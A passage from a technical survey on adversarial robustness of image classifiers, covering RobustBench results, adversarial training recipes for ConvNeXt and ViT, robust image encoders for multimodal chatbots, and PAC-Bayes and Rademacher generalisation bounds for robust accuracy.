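| 22 | WRN-50-2 | 68.76% | 40.60% |

MIMIR uses masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of pictures. It leads the second entry by six images, well within the standard error of about 0.7 points. Amini and colleagues had reported 62.12% under AutoAttack for MeanSparse on Swin-L, which would have been a clear record. The table now lists it at 58.92%, slightly below the same network without MeanSparse, as happened on CIFAR.

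Robust networks also lose clean accuracy on ImageNet. Bunzel found that they were on average 17.88 points less accurate than the best ordinary network and 8.52 points less accurate than ordinary networks with matching architectures. The second figure may be too low, because for many architectures Bunzel used the ordinary network's accuracy from an older training recipe when a better recipe was available.

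### Changing the first layers

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compares ConvNeXt, ViT and an intermediate design, isotropic ConvNeXt, under the same adversarial training. Isotropic ConvNeXt splits the image into patches like a ViT but processes them with convolutions. All three normally begin with a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares and converts each in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional stem, a short series of overlapping 3×3 convolutions that shrink the image gradually. This adds 0.7 million parameters to the small ViT and almost none to the small ConvNeXt.

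They trained only against changes of at most 4/255 per pixel value (an l-infinity limit), then tested the networks against two other threat models. One limits the l2 norm of the change to 2, and the other limits the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, to 75. An attacker could turn up to four values from black to white under the l2 limit, or up to 75 under the l1 limit. Both attacks far exceed the l-infinity limit, so training within that limit gives no guarantee against them.

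| Network | Stem | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The new stem adds 1 to 4 points against the attack used in training and 10 to 13 points against the other two. Singh and colleagues could not explain why it helps so much against attacks not used in training. The effect is much smaller in larger networks. In their 50-epoch runs, the stem added 1.5 points of l2 robustness to ConvNeXt-B and lowered the l1 robustness of ViT-B from 33.1% to 31.2%.

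Among networks of similar size, ConvNeXt does better against the familiar l-infinity attack, and ViT does better against l2 and l1 attacks. With both networks using convolutional stems and trained for 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B (89 million parameters) scores 56.1% for l-infinity, 49.1% for l2 and 23.3% for l1, while ViT-B (87 million) scores 54.7%, 56.3% and 32.1%. An older WRN-50-2 (69 million) scores 38.1%, 22.1% and 4.5%. RobustBench's ImageNet ranking uses only the l-infinity limit, so it does not show which network is most robust in general.

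Using larger images at test time also helped, although it gives the attacker more values to change. Enlarging them from 224 to 256 pixels per side raised ConvNeXt-B from 56.1% to 57.3%.

### Noise, blur and fog

Adversarial training has mixed effects on how well networks handle corruptions that no attacker designed, such as noise, blur and fog. In Croce and colleagues' ranking for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary WRN-28-10 classifies 73.46% correctly. A WRN-70-16 trained against l-infinity changes reaches 82.82%, and one trained against l2 changes reaches 88.23%, but both are larger than the ordinary network and were trained on additional photographs.

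Despite the average gain, adversarially trained networks do much worse than ordinary ones on some corruptions. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, the ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. The average gain may not carry over to ImageNet, where an adversarially trained WRN-50-2 scores 36.09% on corrupted images, below the 39.48% scored by an ordinary ResNet-50, a smaller network.

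### Architecture or training recipe?

The training recipe can change a network's score by more than the gap between most architectures, so the poor results for wide residual networks in the ImageNet table may not mean that they are a poor choice for large images.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, used XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of patches. After ordinary training, a small XCiT has 82.0% accuracy on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 has 76.0%. When researchers added adversarial training to each network's usual recipe, ResNet-50 did better, with a robust accuracy of 35.51% compared with 28.70% for XCiT. Debenedetti and colleagues then removed the heavy data augmentation that transformers normally need, increased the attack limit gradually at the start of training, and penalised large weights more, which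 raised the same XCiT's robust accuracy to 41.78%.

Other networks show differences of a similar size. The figures below are for the same architecture without a convolutional stem, trained by different groups or with different recipes.

| Network | Weakest result | Strongest result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% | 13.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 44.40% | 48.60% | 4.2 |
| Swin-B | 38.30% | 56.16% | 17.9 |
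| ViT-B | 34.40% | 53.50% | 19.1 |

When Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and ViT the same way, with convolutional stems, the two differed by only about 1.5 points at both small and large sizes. Their entries in the ImageNet table are all ConvNeXts and ViTs, so the table does not show how well a wide residual network would do if trained with their recipe.

Broad comparisons can also mix the effects of architecture and training recipe. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, report 47.42% for Swin-B and 41.04% for a 101-layer residual network. Their basic recipes train convolutional networks for 90 epochs with light augmentation and transformers for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. The six-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of architecture alone.

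### Starting from an ordinary network

The most useful part of Singh and colleagues' recipe was training each network on clean ImageNet images before starting adversarial training. This pretraining used no additional images, and starting from a network trained on a larger dataset brought no further benefit. The following table shows robust accuracy as each change was added to networks with convolutional stems.

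| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary trained network | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.1% |

These results help explain why researchers disagreed about augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues started from random weights, and in their small-scale tests, leaving out heavy augmentation improved robust accuracy by 3.84 points. Singh and colleagues could not train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, but when they started from a trained network, heavy augmentation added five points. The ViT gained nothing from heavy augmentation in 50 epochs.

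Weight averaging helped consistently on CIFAR-10 but had little or no effect on robustness in Singh and colleagues' experiments. This may be because training on over a million photographs with heavy augmentation reduces robust overfitting, leaving less for weight averaging to slow.

### Transformers on CIFAR-10

XCiT-L12, the best of the three XCiT entries on CIFAR-10, has 57.58% robust accuracy, 16 points below the leading wide residual network. Debenedetti and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 without the millions of generated images used to train the leading entries.

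Singh and colleagues did the same with ConvNeXt-B. On ImageNet, with the limit raised to 8/255, their network had scored 33.2% and XCiT-L12 28.7%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 it reached 58.17%, 0.6 points ahead of XCiT-L12, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.8 points behind. With the same kind of preparation, the convolutional network did about as well as the transformer, which suggests that XCiT's low rank on CIFAR-10 comes largely from its training.

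Wu, Song and colleagues tested this more directly by training ViTs using images generated by Wang, Pang and colleagues. They split each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, their ViT-B/2 reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under PGD. When generated images made up nine tenths of the training data, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

The fairest comparison between a vision transformer (ViT) and a wide residual network trains both models with the same 50 million generated images, number of epochs (2,000) and batch size. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% accuracy and WRN-70-16 reached 70.69%. The lead is small, and 71.31% was the ViT's best result from five settings of the TRADES weight. With a weight of 5, which worked best for wide residual networks, the ViT reached 70.98%. But the ViT has 85 million parameters, compared with 267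 million for WRN-70-16, and needs 21.9 billion operations per image, compared with 38.8 billion.

The 74.97% result came from a larger ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs. The WRN-94-16, which reached 73.71%, trained for about as many epochs on more generated images, of better quality, so the data do not explain the transformer's lead. Computation might explain some of it. The transformer applies most of its 302 million weights to each of an image's 256 patches, which takes roughly 77 billion operations per image. The WRN-94-16 needs about 53 billion, counted the same way.

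### Adversarial training on a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used far more real images than any of the work above. Their method, AdvXL, reduces computation by training in two stages. The first stage, which makes up most of the training, uses images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels or less and weak attacks of one or two steps. A short second stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks. On ImageNet, running the first stage at 112 pixels instead of full size took a quarter of the computation and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 13 points lower.

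Images from the web come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for an image and its caption. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau}}\right),$$

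where $h^I_i$ and $h^T_i$ are the lists for image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is a learned constant. The loss is small when each image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and vice versa. AdvXL uses this loss both for the attack and for updating the image network, while the text network stays fixed.

Zeyu Wang and colleagues then varied the network, the dataset and the length of training. Robust accuracy here is under 20 steps of PGD.

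| Network | Training images | Images seen in the first stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | plus 13 million labelled images | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | plus 13 million labelled images | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | plus 13 million labelled images | 789 million | 60.5% |
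| ViT-L/16 | plus 400 million web images | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | plus 1.3 billion web images | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H adds only 0.2 points when the models are trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with 13 million more images and longer training. As on CIFAR-10, a larger network needs more data before its size helps much.

The largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points more than the previous best network, and used about 12 times as much computation. On CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 used seven times as much computation as WRN-82-8 and gained only two points, but the generated images it trained on all came from models trained on a small set of photographs. ViT-g/14 trained only against l-infinity changes, but it also has 70.4% robust accuracy for l2 and 46.7% for l1. It does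 not appear in RobustBench's tables.

The amount of training data can change which architecture is more robust. Zeyu Wang and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5% when trained on ImageNet alone, but ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5% when 400 million web images were added. The model sizes differ between the two comparisons, but this is the best evidence that neither family is more robust in all conditions.

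### Robust image encoders for language models

Many chatbots that accept pictures use a CLIP image network as their encoder, which converts the picture into a form the language model can process. An attacker can therefore alter a picture to change the chatbot's answer. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested large adversarially trained encoders in LLaVA, an open model of this kind. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared several encoders in LLaVA.

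The table shows average results on clean images and under a strong attack of up to 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100. FARE is an earlier method that makes CLIP more robust while keeping its outputs close to the originals.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
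| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL without ImageNet fine-tuning, ViT-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Robustness learned from a billion captioned images transfers to the new tasks much better than robustness learned from ImageNet. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on captions is the critical factor and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison does not separate the two, because the network without caption training was also smaller and was trained on far fewer images. The last two rows suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet classes makes an encoder less useful for describing pictures, since the smaller network, which was not fine-tuned this way, did better.

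Adversarial training of the combined system worked only with a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strong attack still reduced performance to zero. With the last encoder in the table, adversarial training raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. They kept the encoder fixed and trained only the language model and the layer connecting the two. Training the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

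A robust image encoder does not protect against altered text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder adversarially too. This made it more robust to altered text while preserving the performance of the robust image encoders used with it.

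## What do generalisation bounds for feedforward networks say about robust accuracy?

Researchers measured the robust accuracies above by attacking networks on test images. A generalisation bound needs no test images. It limits the error on new images using only the training images and the network's weights:

$$\text{error on new images}\ \le\ \text{error on training images}\ +\ \text{a term for the size of the network}.$$

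The inequality holds with high probability, say 99%, over the random choice of training images, provided the new images come from the same distribution. It also holds for every network of a given type at once, which is necessary because training chooses the weights after seeing the images. If the last term exceeds 100%, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

Counting weights, the obvious way to measure a network's size, works badly. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gives the resulting term in the error bound as about $dh/\sqrt{m}$ for a network with $d$ layers of $h$ units and $m$ training images, ignoring logarithms. With three layers of 640 units and CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, this is already 860%. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and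 Telgarsky, 2017) adds a more basic objection. Large networks can fit any labels, even random ones, so a measure based on which labellings a network could produce cannot distinguish a good network from a useless one. Both papers measure the size of the weights instead of their number.

### Spectral complexity

Their bounds apply to plain feedforward networks, which have no shortcuts. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the function $\phi$, here ReLU, acts between layers:

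$$f_w(x) = W_d\,\phi\big(W_{d-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))\big).$$

The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The spectral complexity of the network combines the two:

$$\Phi(f_w) = \big(\|W_1\|_2\cdots\|W_d\|_2\big)^2\left(\frac{\|W_1\|_F^2}{\|W_1\|_2^2}+\cdots+\frac{\|W_d\|_F^2}{\|W_d\|_2^2}\right).$$

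ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the product of the spectral norms limits how much the whole network can enlarge it. Each ratio in the sum is 1 if the matrix has rank one and $h$ if it stretches $h$ directions equally.

The two-pixel classifier used earlier becomes a two-layer network with these matrices:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

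It gives "cat" the score $3x_1-2x_2$ and "dog" the negative of that. The spectral norms are 3 and 2, and the squared Frobenius norms are 13 and 4. Hence

$$\Phi = 3^2\times 2^2\times\Big(\frac{13}{9}+\frac{4}{4}\Big) = 88.$$

The product of the spectral norms is 6, but this network stretches real pictures by a factor of at most $\sqrt{26}\approx5.1$. The product is larger because the direction that $W_1$ stretches most is not the one that $W_2$ stretches most. In a deep network such excesses multiply, as do the norms themselves. The squared product of the norms is about $3\times10^{20}$ for 34 layers with a spectral norm of 2, and 1 for 34 layers with a norm of 1.

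Spectral complexity is of little use without the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Multiplying $W_2$ by 10 changes no prediction, but it raises every margin tenfold and $\Phi$ a hundredfold. The bounds therefore use the ratio $\Phi/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is a margin, which this rescaling does not change. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, a bound that used the margin but not the norms would be invalid, because scaling up the weights would shrink it towards zero.

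Bartlett and colleagues tested the ratio on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by training it on CIFAR-10 once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The two networks had similar margins. When the margins were divided by a version of spectral complexity, those for random labels were clearly smaller, as expected, since no network can learn to predict random labels on new images.

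### The bound for clean images

Let $\hat L_\gamma$ be the share of training images with a margin of at most $\gamma$, $L_0$ the share of new images that the network gets wrong, and $B$ the greatest length of an image as a vector. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of this type satisfies

$$L_0(f_w)\ \le\ \hat L_\gamma(f_w) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(f_w)+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 m}}\right).$$

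The $O$ hides a constant factor. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the second term but raises the first, because more training images fall short of the required margin. Halving the second term takes about four times as many training images.

The bound of Bartlett and colleagues has the same overall shape. In its simplest form, and ignoring logarithms, it replaces $\sqrt{d^2h\,\Phi}$ with

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

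where $\|W\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the weight vectors of all units in a layer. For the two-pixel network the two expressions are nearly equal, 26.5 and 26.1. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the other bound is never worse than theirs. Their own advantage is a simpler proof.

### How the PAC-Bayes proof works

The proof rests on a PAC-Bayes theorem, which concerns networks with random weights. Before seeing any data, the analyst chooses a prior $P$, a probability distribution over weights. After training has produced the weights $w$, the analyst adds random noise $u$ to them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error of the noisy network on new images exceeds its average error on the training images by at most

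$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\big)}{m-1}}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and the prior. More noise makes the two distributions overlap more, which lowers the divergence. The rest of the proof works out how much noise can be added to the weights without changing the network's output too much.

Neyshabur and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and use a Gaussian prior with the same $\sigma$ centred on zero. Suppose the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$, and hence every margin by less than $\gamma/2$. Then any new image that the original network gets wrong has a noisy margin below $\gamma/2$, and any training image with a noisy margin of at most $\gamma/2$ has an original margin below $\gamma$. These two facts turn the guarantee for the noisy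 network into one for the original. The noise only has to stay within the limit half of the time, because leaving out the other cases at most roughly doubles the divergence.

**Bound the change in output.** If the noise $U_i$ in each layer satisfies $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/d$, then

$$|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)|\ \le\ e\,B\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2\ \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

The argument bounds the change in each layer's output, which comes from the change in its input and the noise in its own weights. The layer multiplies the size of the change in its input by at most $(1+1/d)\|W_i\|_2$. The noise in its weights adds at most $\|U_i\|_2$ times the length of its input, and that length is at most $B$ times the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. Over $d$ layers, the factors $1+1/d$ multiply to at most $e\approx2.72$. In the two-pixel network, where $B=\sqrt2$, noise of spectral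 norm 0.01 in each layer can move the output by at most 0.19.

**Pay for the noise.** With probability at least one half, the noise in every layer has a spectral norm of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. If all layers have the same spectral norm $\beta$, the network therefore tolerates noise of about

$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma}{42\,dB\beta^{d-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}}.$$

The divergence is at most $|w|^2/2\sigma^2$, where $|w|^2$ is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms. Substituting for $\sigma$ bounds the divergence by $B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi/\gamma^2$, up to a constant. The spectral norms in $\Phi$ thus come from the network's sensitivity to noise, and the Frobenius norms come from its distance to the prior.

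The proof can assume without loss of generality that all layers have equal spectral norms, since scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and another down by the same factor leaves its output unchanged. The prior must not depend on the trained weights, but $\sigma$ depends on them through $\beta$. The proof therefore fixes a list of possible values of $\beta$ in advance, which adds a term to the bound that is logarithmic in the length of the list.

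### When the weights move, the worst input moves too

The layer-by-layer argument compares two networks on the same image. Under attack, each network has its own worst image. As Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, explain, the proof would now need to limit

$$\big|f_{w+u}(x+\delta_{w+u})-f_w(x+\delta_w)\big|,$$

where $\delta_w$ is the worst change for the weights $w$.

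The difficulty arises even in a linear classifier. If the score for "cat" is $3x_1+0.01x_2$, an attacker lowers it by darkening both pixels. If noise changes the second weight to $-0.01$, the attacker has to brighten the second pixel instead. A change of 0.02 in one weight therefore moves the worst picture by 16/255, the full width of the ball. In a deep network, such a jump could alter all the scores, and the three researchers suspect that no reasonable limit on this change exists without extra assumptions.

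### Linear models and stand-in losses

The earliest attempts used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ on the training images. If a class can match random labels well, a good fit to the real ones is weak evidence that it will do well on new images. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity computed for the worst-case losses within the ball. For losses between 0 and 1, the robust generalisation gap is at most twice this complexity plus a small term for chance.

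Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked it out for linear classifiers, where the worst input has a formula. As in the two-pixel example, an l-infinity attack lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has a length of at most $W$ and images have $n$ pixel values, the attack adds at most

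$$\varepsilon W\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

to the complexity. A matching lower bound shows that the factor $\sqrt n$, about 55 for CIFAR-10, is unavoidable. It disappears if the sum of the absolute weights is at most $W$.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to other attacks. If the attacker has a limit in the $l_r$ norm and the weights in the $l_p$ norm, the extra term is

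$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt m}\max\big(n^{1-1/r-1/p},\,1\big).$$

When the l2 norm of the weights is bounded ($p=2$), the factor is $\sqrt n$ against l-infinity attacks and 1 against l2 attacks. This suggests choosing the penalty on the weights to suit the attack. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, confirm that this choice matters more as the allowed perturbations grow, at least for binary classification with little data.

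Deeper networks have no formula for the worst input, so researchers replaced the worst-case loss with a larger one that is easier to analyse. Yin and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, using a computable upper bound on how far an attack can lower the margin. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) covers networks of any depth by treating each path through the network separately. This allows the attacker in the analysis to change the image differently for each path, which no real attacker can do.

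Both results are valid upper limits on the error under attack, but their training term also uses the replacement loss, which can be large even if no permitted change fools the network on any training image. The bounds therefore do not limit the robust generalisation gap. Awasthi and colleagues avoided the replacement loss, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### A lower limit on the gradient

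Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, adapted the PAC-Bayes proof to specific attacks. One of them is a single step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient. If the gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can swing its direction completely. They therefore assumed that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image has a length of at least $\kappa$ at every point the attack can reach. Under this assumption, spectral complexity grows by a factor of

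$$\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,P_d\,\big(P_1+P_2+\cdots+P_d\big)\right)^2.$$

Here $P_i$ is the product of the spectral norms of the first $i$ layers. For two layers with spectral norms 3 and 2, $\varepsilon=0.031$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the factor is about 315. The factor grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero.

Farnia and colleagues report that their experiments supported the assumption on standard image tasks. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network assigns higher probability to the correct class, so the better a network fits its training images, the smaller $\kappa$ has to be. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and its guarantee covers only three named attacks.

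Limiting the spectral norms during adversarial training, a method motivated by the bound, raised an AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images by 9 percentage points under the single-step attack and 11 under the multi-step attack.

### Covering numbers

Another measure of a class of networks is its covering number, the length of the shortest finite list such that every network in the class behaves almost like one on the list. Bartlett and colleagues built their list layer by layer, holding each layer's inputs fixed while covering its weights. This fails under attack because the worst image, and therefore each layer's inputs, depends on all the layers, including later ones.

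Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, a paper first posted in 2022, cover the weights themselves instead of the layers' outputs. They also show that two networks' worst-case losses never differ by more than their ordinary losses do on one suitably chosen altered image. This gave the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks:

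$$O\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{d\log d}\ \prod_{i=1}^{d}M_i}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $M_i$ limits the Frobenius norm of layer $i$. They also proved a lower bound of order $(B+\varepsilon)\prod M_i/\sqrt m$, so only the dependence on width and depth could still improve.

That dependence makes the bound much looser. The new bound has an extra factor of about $h$ compared with the best similar bound for clean images. Since $h$ also counts the input layer, it is at least 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Frobenius norms can also exceed spectral norms by a factor of up to $\sqrt h$ in each layer, and these factors multiply across layers.

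The theorem for several classes includes its constants, so the bound is easy to calculate for the two-pixel network, which has only eight weights. For pixel values up to 1 and changes of up to 8/255, the theorem limits the robust generalisation gap to about $3{,}800/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. Even if every training picture had a worst-case margin above 4, the bound would be vacuous until the training set had more than 900,000 pictures.

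Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, derived bounds for many attackers and models, including deep networks, from the complexity of the function class and of the set of changes the attacker may make. For smooth losses, their bounds can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt m$. Xiao, Sun and Luo judge both groups' bounds to be considerably larger than the corresponding bounds for clean images.

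Other researchers analyse the training algorithm instead of the weights. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao et al., 2022) derives bounds for stochastic gradient descent which suggest that, in long training runs, robust test accuracy falls as $\varepsilon$ grows.

### Treating the worst-case margin as a function

Xiao, Sun and Luo removed the extra assumptions from the PAC-Bayes proof by asking for less. Whether an attack succeeds depends only on the margin, so the proof does not need to follow all the scores at the worst image. They define the worst-case margin

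$$\mathrm{RM}(f_w(x),y)=\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(f_w(x')[y]-\max_{j\ne y}f_w(x')[j]\Big)$$

and treat it as an ordinary function of the original image $x$ and the weights. The network withstands every permitted change to $x$ exactly when this number is positive.

The key lemma shows that a worst-case value is almost as stable as the function it comes from. Let $g_w(x)$ be any single number that a network with weights $w$ computes, and let $G_w(x)$ be its minimum over the ball around $x$. Suppose that for every input,

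$$|g_w(x)-g_{w'}(x)|\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{d}A_i\,|x|\,\|W_i-W_i'\|.$$

Then

$$|G_w(x)-G_{w'}(x)|\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{d}A_i\,(|x|+\varepsilon)\,\|W_i-W_i'\|.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $a$ be the worst input for $w$ and $b$ the worst input for $w'$. Since $a$ minimises $g_w$, $g_w(a)\le g_w(b)$, and therefore

$$G_w(x)-G_{w'}(x)=g_w(a)-g_{w'}(b)\ \le\ g_w(b)-g_{w'}(b).$$

Swapping the roles of the two networks gives

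$$G_{w'}(x)-G_w(x)\ \le\ g_{w'}(a)-g_w(a).$$

Both networks receive the same input on the right-hand side of each line, so the assumption applies. That input lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so its length is at most $|x|+\varepsilon$.

The attacker's best move can change abruptly while the damage it does hardly changes. In the linear example, changing the second weight from 0.01 to $-0.01$ made the worst picture jump across the ball, but the worst score for the cat at $(0.50,\ 0.70)$ only fell from 1.4126 to 1.3986, a difference of 0.0140. By the lemma, this difference can be no larger than the gap between the two classifiers' scores on the second classifier's worst picture, which is 0.0146.

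The remaining steps follow Neyshabur and colleagues. A margin is the difference between two scores, so the change in a clean margin is at most twice the change in the output. With the key lemma, noise $U_i$ in the weights changes the worst-case margin between any two classes by at most

$$2e\,(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2\ \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

The PAC-Bayes step then requires the noise to change worst-case margins by less than $\gamma/2$, instead of changing scores by less than $\gamma/4$. The rest of the argument stays the same. The proof no longer depends on how far the scores move under attack, which remains an open question.

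### Theorem 1: from $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$

Let $R_0$ be the share of new images on which some permitted change fools the network, which is one minus its true robust accuracy. Let $\hat R_\gamma$ be the share of training images with a worst-case margin of at most $\gamma$. For attacks with an l2 limit of $\varepsilon$, the main theorem of Xiao, Sun and Luo states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ReLU network of this type satisfies

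$$R_0(f_w)\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma(f_w)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(f_w)+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right).$$

This bound differs from the one for clean images only in its definition of the margin and in having $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. The two bounds are identical when $\varepsilon=0$. The theorem requires no lower limit on the gradient and covers every attack within the ball.

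The bound is hard to apply to a real network because $\hat R_\gamma$ depends on worst-case margins. PGD can overestimate these margins, which makes the computed $\hat R_\gamma$ too small. A strict guarantee would need certified margins for the training images.

The theorem assumes that the set of permitted changes is a ball, but the method also works for other sets. If no altered image has norm greater than $D$, the same proof gives a bound with $D$ in place of $B+\varepsilon$, which could cover rotations or colour shifts. The researchers also apply the method to a simple residual network.

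Better bounds for clean images could carry over in the same way, as long as their proofs limit how much the margin changes when noise is added to the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues hoped that other priors and kinds of noise would tighten their spectral bound. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) revisits that bound, also for clean images.

### Why 8/255 adds only 3%

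RobustBench's main track uses the l-infinity norm, for which the theorem needs an adjustment. $B$ becomes the largest pixel value, and a factor of $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, multiplies $B+\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values up to 1, this gives

$$\sqrt{3{,}072}\times\Big(1+\frac{8}{255}\Big)\approx 55.4\times1.031.$$

The bound for clean images also contains the factor of 55.4 when only the largest pixel value is known, because an all-white image has a length of 55.4. The attack itself adds 3.1%, and the other standard limits add even less.

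| Dataset and limit | $B$ | $\varepsilon$ | Increase from $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 1 | 0.031 | 3.1% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 1 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 55.4 | 0.5 | 0.9% |

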